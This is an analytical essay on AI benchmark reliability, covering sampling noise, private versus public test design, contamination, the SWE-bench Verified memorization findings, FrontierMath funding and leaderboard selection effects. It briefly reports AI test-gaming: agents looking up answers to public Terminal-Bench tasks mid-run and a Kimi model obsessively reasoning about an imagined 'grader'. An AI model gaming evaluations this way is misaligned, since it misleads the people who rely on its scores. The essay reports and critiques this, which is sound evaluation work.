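Repeated runs measure run-to-run noise, which occurs because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 tasks and a weight of 15% in version 5. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 30 tasks, and always passes or always fails each of the other 40, its score on one run will typically be off by 3.9 percentage points. Artificial Analysis averages three runs, which reduces this error to 2.3 points, or about 0.3 points on the index. Since the noise in different tests partly cancels out, a margin of around ±1 for the whole index is plausible.

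Rerunning the same 70 tasks can't show how the models would have done on 70 different ones. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra beat Opus by 63% to 59%, a difference of about three tasks. Leaving run-to-run noise aside, suppose Astra alone solved seven tasks, Opus alone solved four, and the two had the same result on the other 59. If the 70 tasks are a random sample of the scientific work the test is meant to represent, the 95% interval for Astra's lead is roughly 4 ± 9 percentage points. With the test weighted at 15% of the index, that is 0.6 ± 1.4 index points.

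In this example, the top model leads the second by one point, but the choice of questions in one test makes that lead uncertain by more than a point. Other tests in the index are small too, with 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 40 in the CritPt subset. The ±1% also doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of tests and weights, since every repeat uses the same ones.

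## The case for private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues would hide a test's content and publish its design. Defenders and critics of private tests mostly argue about whether to hide a test, without separating the two.

They define content as the questions, the answer key, the decision rule for whether a response matches the key, and the aggregation procedure that combines the results into a single score. Design is the ability the test's makers want to measure (the "construct" in psychological testing) and the evidence that the scores measure it. For example, FrontierCode's content is its tasks and their grading. Its design is the claim that a high score means a maintainer would accept the model's code, plus whatever evidence Cognition can offer for that claim.

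Truong and colleagues would keep the test's content private to prevent contamination, but publish its design so that readers can judge whether it measures what it claims to. A supposed test of general intelligence might mostly reward coding or recall of facts, and readers can object to this only if they know what the test covers. A statement of purpose also adds little risk of contamination, since it contains no answers to memorise.

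A public design addresses only part of the critics' complaint. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading individual tasks, and a perfectly documented design wouldn't have revealed them.

### Five tests and what they disclose

Truong and colleagues treat the SAT as the main precedent. The College Board keeps live SAT questions confidential and supervises the exam. According to its *Research and Test Development* page, the public framework for the digital SAT covers the full specifications, the scoring and how the exam adapts to each student. The College Board also publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades in different demographic groups, which admissions officers can use without seeing the questions.

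However, the SAT has been less secret than this account suggests. In 1979 New York adopted a law that required testing agencies to give the state their exams, along with studies of validity and fairness, and allowed students to obtain the questions and correct answers (Education Week, 1990). The College Board and other agencies sued in 1990 for permission to offer some exams without disclosure (Walsh, *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law*, 1990). The later text of the law exempts the SAT from the general rule if the College Board discloses a set number of used exams each year, at most four (New York State Senate, *Disclosure of test contents*). That number is based only on paper-and-pencil sittings, so it isn't clear what the College Board must disclose now that the SAT is digital. For decades, outsiders could read some real SAT questions after the exam, which may have contributed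 to its reputation along with its public design.

For its Face Recognition Vendor Test, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes software from any company that wants to enter and runs it on images the companies haven't seen. It often keeps the images secret afterwards, but it publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of problems such as demographic bias. Truong and colleagues attribute the test's credibility largely to NIST being a government body with no commercial stake in the results.

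Scale AI hides the questions and scoring thresholds behind its SEAL leaderboards. It is less clear how much of the design the company publishes. Truong and colleagues praise its open methodology in their text but rate the openness of its design only low to moderate in their summary table, because Scale AI discloses broad task categories and few specifics. Trust in SEAL depends on the outside review Scale AI promised and on the reputation of Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI developers.

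Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings. Truong and colleagues class the content as fairly private because new prompts keep arriving, even though the site releases prompts, answers and votes. People trust the ratings largely because of this openness, although some developers have tested many private variants of a model there and published only the best.

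Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is close to the opposite of SEAL. Its makers publish almost all of the prompts, outputs and scoring code for 42 scenarios, withholding some medical items to protect patients. Anyone can check the results, but developers can also train on the published questions.

### What a public design can reveal

M-GATE, a much smaller project than any of these, comes close to what Truong and colleagues want. It is a test of language skills from RWS TrainAI, part of the translation company RWS. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes one task in which models judge whether single sentences in 30 languages contain a mistake, and another in which they translate English sentences into a different language and back.

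RWS withholds only the live sentences and their answers and scoring notes. It publishes the exact prompts, the method for writing and choosing sentences, the grading rubric, and a comparison of its AI judges with professional human graders on 300 translations. It also releases some unused sentences as examples.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores only 0.36 on grammar, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but it scores 0.94 on ordinary mistakes. The published method helps explain the difference. The linguists kept only sentences that fooled at least two of five chosen models, and RWS then picked the hardest of those.

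The selection method also puts the five models at a disadvantage. Burkert and colleagues rescored every model on sentences that had qualified without help from a particular developer's model. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. A reader who saw the scores but not the selection method would have no reason to suspect this bias.

However, only RWS could measure it. Outsiders can work out what to ask by reading the method, but they need the owner of the sentences to find the answer. Burkert and colleagues argue that readers can trust the scores without seeing the items because human graders confirmed the AI judges. That is reasonable for the translation scores, but the grammar answers depend on the agreement of three linguists per language, and outsiders have to take RWS's word for how carefully the linguists worked.

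Keeping questions private also means withholding most of what the models write. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of small language models on hard science problems, was designed to store no question text. A check before release still found 5,669 matches with question text across 198 files, because the models had restated the questions while reasoning. HELM's readers can look through the models' answers to see where they went wrong, but the owner of a private test can't offer this without leaking the test.

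### Are the weights content or design?

Truong and colleagues count the aggregation procedure as content, which they would keep private. Their example is Chatbot Arena, where developers know the Elo formula and can tune their models to win votes. Yet they also list "scoring methods" as part of the design that should be public. This contradiction matters for a composite index because its aggregation procedure is mainly a list of weights, which critics of such indices want to see.

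The critics have the better argument. Artificial Analysis weights the four categories of its index equally, and those weights are part of its definition of intelligence. If it moved weight from coding to science, the index would measure something different.

Hidden weights can push developers to work on more than one skill, as Ederer and colleagues showed, but only under demanding conditions. They would also be hard to keep secret. Suppose an index averages coding and writing, and a model that scores 60 in coding and 40 in writing gets a total of 52. If w is the weight on coding, then

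60w + 40(1 − w) = 52

so w must be 0.6. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index has ten weighted scores, because AA-Omniscience supplies two. The weights add up to 100%, so exact scores from nine sufficiently different models would be enough to find all of them. Rounding would make it harder, but the index ranks many more than nine models. To protect the weights, Artificial Analysis would have to withhold the component scores too. Readers could then no longer recompute the total or look up the one skill they care about.

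Even the SAT, the standard example of a test with private content, has public scoring rules. The College Board's *SAT Suite Technical Resources* explain scaling, which converts raw results into reported scores.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, also want the aggregation rule to be public, but they would temporarily hide part of what Truong and colleagues call design. They propose an occasional exam in which developers commit to a final model before learning even the types of task. The organisers announce the scoring rules in advance and publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the tasks. After the exam, they release the tasks and the code.

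Cruz and Aji sum this up as "surprise in content, predictability in rules". Hiding the task types gives developers a reason to prepare broadly that a public construct doesn't give them. But each set of tasks can be used only once, while an index has to keep adding new models. The exam is also still a proposal.

### Who runs the test

Truong and colleagues rate every case except the SAT on three scales:

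| Evaluation | Privacy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
| SEAL | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |
| HELM | Low | High | High |

SEAL is rated as having the least open design and the least trust, which fits their argument. But NIST is rated as more trusted than Chatbot Arena, although the two have the same ratings for privacy and design. NIST is also rated as trusted as HELM, although it publishes less. Four judgements by one group of researchers can't prove much, but they suggest that trust depends on who runs a test as well as on what they publish.

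Publishing the same kinds of documents as NIST would not make a start-up as independent as NIST. Government agencies scrutinise the NIST reports they rely on, and New York's legislature has regulated the College Board for decades. Artificial Analysis publishes its methodology by choice and could publish less at any time.

A public design also needs evidence that a higher score predicts better work for the people who use the model. Artificial Analysis explains how it runs and scores each test, but that doesn't show that its scores predict this. Such evidence is harder to get for AI models than for students, whom the College Board can follow through four years of college. Artificial Analysis changed the component tests of its index three times between June and October 2026, so a study of the June version's predictive value would soon have been out of date.

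An owner without NIST's standing can at least let some outsiders see the hidden material. *EA-Graph* (2026) presents a test for coding agents. The test's makers publish its design and give the hidden material, including the answers, to people who can justify a request. Each copy contains a canary string, a unique piece of text that identifies the copy if it later turns up online or in training data. A critic with a copy could find a wrong answer, but the owner still decides who gets a copy.

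### The developer receives every question

The comparison with the SAT is weakest on leaks. Students may be able to pass on more of an exam than the little that Truong and colleagues suggest. The New York Times' *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* (2026) described sites in China that sell test questions. Still, a cheating ring has to work to collect the questions, while an AI developer receives them automatically with every test.

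NIST avoids this exposure by running the companies' software itself. An index maker can do the same with an open-weight model, but not with Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, whose developers don't release the weights. Cruz and Aji would therefore label results for the two kinds of model with different levels of assurance.

RWS uses contract terms that forbid training on its sentences, or storing them, wherever a developer offers such terms. Some developers don't, and because RWS doesn't replace the sentences, their exposure grows over time. Sending the grammar sentences without their answers protects them better. Half of them contain an error, and a developer that logged them would still need expert linguists to tell which half. The translation task is more exposed because RWS has to give the scoring notes to AI judges from three outside providers.

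Another precaution is to keep spare questions. *NitiBench+* (2026) divides the 1,670 questions in a test on Thai law into 498 public ones, 500 private ones for the leaderboard, and 672 held in reserve in case the private ones leak. It draws the public and private sets in the same way, so a model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it.

This comparison can easily miss a leak of the private set, because if a developer trains on both sets, both scores rise and the gap may disappear. An owner who waits for proof of a leak may act too late, so there is good reason to follow Truong and colleagues' advice and keep changing the hidden questions.

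## Whether private tests rank models more accurately than public ones

Keeping questions hidden and replacing them when they leak is expensive, and worth the money only if a private test ranks models more accurately than a public one. Contamination raises scores, but if every model gained the same amount from leaked questions, a public test would still rank them correctly.

### When memory changes the order

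Suppose a model can solve a share a of new problems, and remembers the answers to a share r of the problems it can't solve. Its score on a public test is then

a + r(1 − a)

If two models can solve 60% and 40% of new problems, and each has memorized the answers to a quarter of the problems it would otherwise miss, they score 70% and 55%. The order is still right, but the lead has shrunk from 20 points to 15 because the weaker model had more to gain. When all models have memorized the same fraction r of the answers they would otherwise miss, contamination multiplies every gap by 1 − r, so it narrows the gaps but never reverses the order.

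A weaker model can overtake a stronger one only if it has memorized more of the test answers. Suppose the stronger model has memorized none. A model that can solve 40% of new problems would need to have memorized over half of the answers it would otherwise miss to overtake one that can solve 70%. Much less memorization is needed when the models are close. A model that can solve 58% would overtake one that can solve 60% by memorizing just 5% of the answers it would otherwise miss.

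Score gaps between models should widen on questions that haven't leaked, even when every developer's training data contains the same leaks, so a wide gap on a private test isn't by itself a sign that anybody cheated.

Deliberate training on a test can cause much bigger reversals. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which a small Llama model, with 13 billion parameters, matched GPT-4 on public tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The small model matched GPT-4 after fine-tuning (extra training on selected material), but was clearly weaker in ordinary use. The experiment shows that contamination can badly distort a ranking, but not that it has done so on any particular leaderboard.

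### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. OpenAI found that some tasks were faulty and that models had memorized some of the answers. To test for memorization, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the solutions, and it had 15 turns per task to draw out details that a model could give only through prior exposure.

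All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced much of a task's description and the fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the instructions didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the idea that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which was correct.

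If all 31 successes came from memory, memorization added 6.2 percentage points to the score on a test of 500 tasks. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination on that scale could account for six months of apparent progress, or for the whole difference between two leading models.

The evidence that leaks change how models rank is much weaker. OpenAI found leaks in models from three competing developers but doesn't estimate what each would have scored without them. It reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but if all three gained about equally, their ranking stayed the same. OpenAI had good reason to drop the test as a measure of progress, but its findings don't show whether the test ranked the models in the wrong order.

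Avoiding leaks also isn't enough to make a test accurate. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement partly because it found fewer and milder signs that models had memorized it, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI later judged about 30% of the test to be broken.

### An audit that damages the questions

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether some models depend on memory more than others by having them answer questions through a relay (*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*). In the clean condition, one copy of a model passed on the question as completely as it could, and a second copy answered from that message alone. In the noisy condition, one or more copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and a final copy answered from their combined messages. Every model got the same 100 multiple-choice questions from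 a public test.

Many of the models did better in the noisy condition, even though damaging a question shouldn't make it easier, and the gains varied widely between models. Song and colleagues think the fragments prompted the models to recall leaked material. If they are right, two models with the same score can differ greatly in how much of it comes from memory, which can make a ranking based on those scores wrong.

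There are other explanations. Several copies read the question, and each may keep a different useful detail or solve part of the problem while rewording it. With only 100 questions, the difference could also be chance. If 20 answers change between the conditions and each is equally likely to improve or get worse, the score will typically move by about 4.5 points. The more relay sizes the researchers try, the more likely one is to beat the clean condition by luck.

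Running the same procedure on newly written questions would be a good control. If the gains disappeared, memorization would be by far the best explanation. Until someone does that, the audit is a reason to suspect uneven contamination, but I wouldn't adjust any model's rank because of it.

### Fresh questions instead of secret ones

Liang and colleagues avoid leaks with ArxivRoll, a system that builds a new test from recent research papers every six months, uses it once and then publishes it. Models have to put shuffled sentences back in order, fill in missing sentences or pick the passage that comes next. The test has limited time to leak before models take it, and anyone can inspect it afterwards.

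To estimate how much a public test flatters a model, Liang and colleagues compare it with a new test in the same subject. For one such pair, their "rugged score" is

2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

This is the gap between the two scores divided by their average. A model that scores 80% on a public maths test and 40% on the new one gets 0.67, and so does a model that scores 60% and 30%. The full measure averages this over many pairs of tests and adds a similar term for unpaired tests.

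A score of 0.67 doesn't prove contamination, because ordering the sentences of a maths paper is a different skill from solving a maths problem, and may be harder. The measure is more useful for comparing models. If most models get 0.3 on a pair of tests and one gets 0.67, that model's score needs an explanation. Liang and colleagues also allow ranks instead of percentages, which removes the effect of one test being harder for all models.

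The ArxivRoll results give an idea of how often two tests disagree for reasons other than leaked questions. The results are given as Kendall's correlations, which convert directly into the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order. ArxivRoll and Chatbot Arena agree on roughly 78% to 80% of pairs, depending on the type of question. ArxivRoll's own three question types agree with each other on only 84% to 89%, so they disagree on about one pair in seven, even though all three come from new papers and contamination should hardly affect them. A public test and a private test could easily disagree that often without any leak.

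An older experiment controlled better for other differences. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems that matched the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems. Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems, and whole families of models did consistently worse, but the leading models of the time barely dropped. Such uneven losses can change the rankings in the middle of a leaderboard without changing the top, which counts against the assumption that contamination mainly inflates the leaders' scores.

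### Public and private tests from one evaluator

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs public and private tests on the same models. CAISI (2026) reported in May on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On the tests CAISI had committed to in advance, it was closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

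CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about another Chinese model in July. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

The two evaluations together cover seven models on PortBench and on two public tests, SWE-bench Verified and CTF-Archive-Diamond (a set of 285 hacking challenges).

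| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32% |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. Contamination may not explain the wider gap, because DeepSeek also trails by 39 points on a public test (last column). GPT-5.4 mini drops from 73% on SWE-bench Verified to 41% on PortBench, slightly more than DeepSeek does, so anyone who takes DeepSeek's drop as evidence that it learned the test should suspect GPT-5.4 mini too.

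The public SWE-bench Verified and the private PortBench put the models in almost the same order, matching on 19 of 21 pairs. One of the two reversals, between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek, is well within the margin of error. The other is real, with Opus 4.8 beating GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and losing by 17 on the private one. But GPT-5.5 also beats Opus 4.8 by 22 points on the public hacking test, so it may just be better at that kind of work. The two public tests also order two pairs differently.

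Faulty tasks could explain much of why GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek is smaller on SWE-bench Verified than on PortBench. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, are a fair way to compare gaps on tests of different difficulty. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.5 times DeepSeek's on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 times on PortBench. If neither model could pass any of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 97% on the remaining tasks and DeepSeek about 89%, and GPT-5.5's odds would be 4 times DeepSeek's. This calculation is rough, and the top two scores in the table suggest that models can pass some of the 82 tasks, whether by skill or by memory. Still, a public test with many broken tasks can hide a large difference between models even if none of them has seen the answers.

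CAISI ran the two Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never received the PortBench tasks. It used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, which meant sending the tasks outside its own servers. Nothing suggests that either company took advantage of this, but over repeated rounds of testing, this setup protects the tasks better from Chinese developers than from American ones.

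### The open-weight gap in version 5

The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. In version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi as open-weight, although Moonshot hadn't released the weights at the time. The private share of the index rose from 45% to 60% in the same update, but that doesn't by itself show that the gap grew because private questions lowered the scores of models trained on public ones.

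The scores on individual tests don't support this. Each test contributes its weight times the difference between the two models' scores:

| Component test | Private? | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 at least |
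| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Other five tests | Three of the five | 50% | – | – | About 0.9 at most |
| Total | | 100% | 58 | 46 | 12 |

The limit for FrontierCode comes from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score of 28%, the highest of any open-weight model. The last contribution is what remains of the 12 points after subtracting the other contributions. It could be off by up to a point because Artificial Analysis rounds the totals.

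Four tests, two public and two private, carry half the index's weight and account for nearly all of the gap between Opus and Kimi. On the other half, the two models are close to even overall. That half includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test on which Kimi has the highest score of any model (67%), and two private tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together carry 30% of the weight.

Relative to the tests' weight in the index, Kimi probably trails Opus by more on the public tests than on the private ones. The public tests make up 40% of the index, so they would account for 4.8 points of the gap if it were spread evenly. Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond alone contribute 6.85 points. Assuming the two models are level on GDP.pdf, Opus would have to trail Kimi by about 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to bring the public total down to 4.8. Opus would then have scored around 46%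 on that test, compared with 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

The two tests added in version 5 are the easiest to compare because each has a weight of 15%. Kimi trails Opus by 25 points on the public test, Terminal-Bench-Science, and by at least 18 on the private one, FrontierCode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trails Opus by 46 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 13%, and by 18 on FrontierCode. If contamination had raised DeepSeek's public scores, it would probably trail by more on the private test than on the public one.

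### Why the gap widened anyway

Version 5 spread out scores. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at low and maximum effort grew from 20 points in version 4.3 to 29 in version 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled from 10 to 20. A model has the same training data at every effort setting, so differences in contamination between developers can't have caused the wider gaps. Removing leaked questions might have contributed a little, if a model can recall an answer without much effort. Stretching a 3-point gap by the same factors would give only 4 to 6 points, so the new scale accounts for part of the open-weight gap but not all of it.

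CritPt shows how a harder test can widen the gap between models' scores. It was private both before and after the update, but version 5 leaves out its 30 easiest problems. If Opus and Kimi can both solve all of those, they would score about 78% and 69% on the full set of 70, a gap of 9 points. On the 40 remaining problems, the gap is 16 points.

Easy tests were also dropped from the index, including AA-LCR, a public test of reasoning over long documents. An earlier model, Kimi K3, had already scored 89% on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. No other model could beat that score by more than 11 points, however much better the model was. Dropping such a test allows larger gaps between models' scores, whether its replacement is public or private.

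The kind of work tested also changed, and Kimi models are unusually uneven across tasks. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat every other tested model at building web interfaces, as judged by human voters, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. Giving scientific research more weight in an index will lower such a model's score.

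Kimi may still have been prepared for tests. Kimi K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and K3.1 Pro scored 67%. But K3.1 Pro scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses the same command-line format. Opus dropped by at most 8 points between the two tests and GPT-6 Astra by at most 4, because neither scored above 67% on the first. Heavy training on Terminal-Bench tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a real improvement in general computer work that didn't extend to science.

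Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably contains many older tasks since, according to the Terminal-Bench release notes, its makers created it by removing tasks that had become too easy and fixing 19 others. The maintainers also caught some agents looking up solutions to the public tasks on the internet during version 2.0 runs, and now give those attempts a score of zero.

*Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* is by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists and read through many of Kimi K3's 2,544 attempts at the company's biology tasks. The model constantly referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and spent a lot of effort guessing what the test's author wanted. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, well below what LatchBio had expected from its coding scores. The weakness in biology could just mean that Moonshot concentrated on coding, but the talk of graders is harder to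 explain without a lot of training on test-like tasks. A model can show that habit on a private test as easily as on a public one.

### The comparison that would separate the causes

Difficulty, subject and secrecy all changed at once in version 5, so the effect of secrecy cannot be isolated from the total scores. Randomly splitting the questions could isolate it. The test's owner would write one large pool of questions, randomly assign each to a public or a private half, publish the public half and wait for developers to train new models. Both halves would cover the same subjects at the same difficulty, apart from chance differences.

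Suppose a new model from one developer then scored 70% on the public half and 64% on the private half, while its rival scored 66% and 65%. The first model would lead on public questions and trail on private ones, most likely because it had been exposed to the published half. If Kimi trailed Opus by 3 points on the public half of such a test and by 12 on the private half, that would support the same explanation for the version 5 gap.

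Models that developers finished before the test was published make a good control, because they can't have trained on either half. If they score 2 points higher on the public half, its questions happen to be easier, and the test's owner can subtract those 2 points from later models' scores on that half.

Few tests have closely matched public and private sets. The Thai law test NitiBench+ comes close, with about 500 questions in each set. SWE-Bench Pro's public and private tasks come from different kinds of software project, so a difference in scores could reflect the code rather than whether the tasks are public. The public samples of AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience don't qualify either, because neither is a simple random draw from the test's questions.

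The main obstacle is the number of tasks needed. With 500 questions in each half, a model that solves about 60% of them will typically score 3 points differently on the two halves by chance. An effect as large as the 6 points that memory may have added to GPT-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified would be only just detectable. FrontierCode has 132 tasks, and splitting them into halves of 66 would raise the typical chance difference to nearly 9 points. Its owner would need several times as many of these laborious tasks and would have to publish half of them.

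## How privileged access and money can bias a private test

Splitting a test into public and private halves works only if developers never see the private half, and some may see it. A developer can gain information or influence that its rivals lack by having its model tested, paying for a test, or owning part of the company that runs one. Because the test is private, outsiders have trouble telling whether anyone has used such an advantage.

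### Questions in the developer's logs

The most common kind of access comes from testing itself, because the developer of a closed model, or the cloud company that runs it, receives every question. Companies often keep copies of these requests to bill customers, fix faults and catch misuse. In a test of agents, these records could also include the files the model opened and the steps it took.

The log wouldn't contain the answers, so to exploit it, a developer would have to get the questions solved or train on new ones of the same kind. Developers whose models grade a test can learn more. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Claude, GPT and Gemini models check AA-Briefcase submissions against the secret grading criteria, and each request includes the task, one criterion and the submission. Each criterion always goes to the same judge, and the three judges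 split the work about equally. If Artificial Analysis reaches these judges through their developers' own services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each log about a third of the criteria. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have no model on the panel, so they could log only the tasks.

An index maker can ask for a no-retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete each request and reply after its model answers. This goes further than a promise not to train on the data, because a developer that keeps the questions can still study them. But the index maker can't inspect the developer's computers, so a breach would probably go unnoticed. The test's owner has to trust the promise unless they use secure computation, which would let those computers process questions without revealing them.

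*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers who host their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. Developers whose models run on someone else's computers often have to rely on public data or request 20% of the data involving their models. By the paper's estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

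Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, keeping the training budget fixed. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts whose answers are judged by an AI. The added Arena data did little to improve results on other tasks.

LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard involves no human votes and doesn't represent its leaderboard. That is a fair defence of Arena, but ArenaHard's fixed prompts and AI judge make it much like a private test such as AA-Briefcase. The experiment suggests that a developer could gain a lot on such a test by training on similar questions.

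### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer that pays for a test may see much more of it than other developers do. FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics that Epoch AI presented in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed at the same time that OpenAI had funded the test.

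Epoch AI explained the terms a month later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and got permission before the o3 announcement.

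Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about any of this. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* reports that they had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email. Its author believed that most of them expected only Epoch AI to run the test and the questions and answers to stay fully private. The headline of Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, gives an idea of the reaction.

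The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted the organization should have pushed harder for openness. Besiroglu also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train its models on the benchmark. Under such an agreement, a developer could still compare several versions of a model on the problems and announce the best one, or find out which kinds of mathematics its models need more training in. Epoch AI's account contains no evidence that OpenAI did either.

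Epoch AI's main technical safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. The set came too late to check o3's record, because Epoch AI was still finalising it in January. In *bruce's Shortform*, bruce warned readers of the Effective Altruism Forum against assuming that it already existed.

A set of 50 problems can also reveal only large distortions. If a model solves 25% of the problems, its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 will typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance. Comparing the two scores could expose a developer that had doubled its score by misusing the solutions, but would usually miss one that had gained five points that way.

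Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. The clients listed on its *Support Us* page include xAI, for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic, for a small pilot in 2024.

Some of Anthropic's later models have also scored close to 90% on FrontierMath's hardest problems, even though Anthropic doesn't own the problems that OpenAI commissioned. A lab can therefore score high without owning the test, but this doesn't show whether access helped o3.

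### The best of many tries

A developer can raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, even if it learns nothing about the questions. Singh and colleagues studied records of 2 million head-to-head battles on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that some developers had done this under anonymous names. Between January and March 2025, Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27 anonymous versions by their count, and Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for vision models.

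Suppose a model's true rating is 1200, and luck with voters moves each measured rating up or down by 10 points with equal probability. A developer that enters one copy gets 1200 on average. If it enters two identical copies and publishes the higher rating, it gets 1210 unless both copies are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 1205. With five copies, the average is above 1209, although the model is no better.

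Real measurement errors vary in size and roughly follow a bell curve. The average gain from publishing the best of several identical copies is then the typical error (the standard deviation) multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of copies:

| Copies tested | 1 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, in typical errors | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, on the real leaderboard. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the typical error was about 10. With that much noise, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true rating.

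They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. This test is closer to what happens in practice, because a developer usually has several such candidates near the end of training, each slightly better at different things. Some of the 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed most of the findings. Besides its objection about ArenaHard, it made these points:

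| Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|
| Fully open-source models get about 9% of the data | Open models get 40.9%, counting open-weight models such as Llama |
| Private testing can add about 100 points | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new votes arrive |
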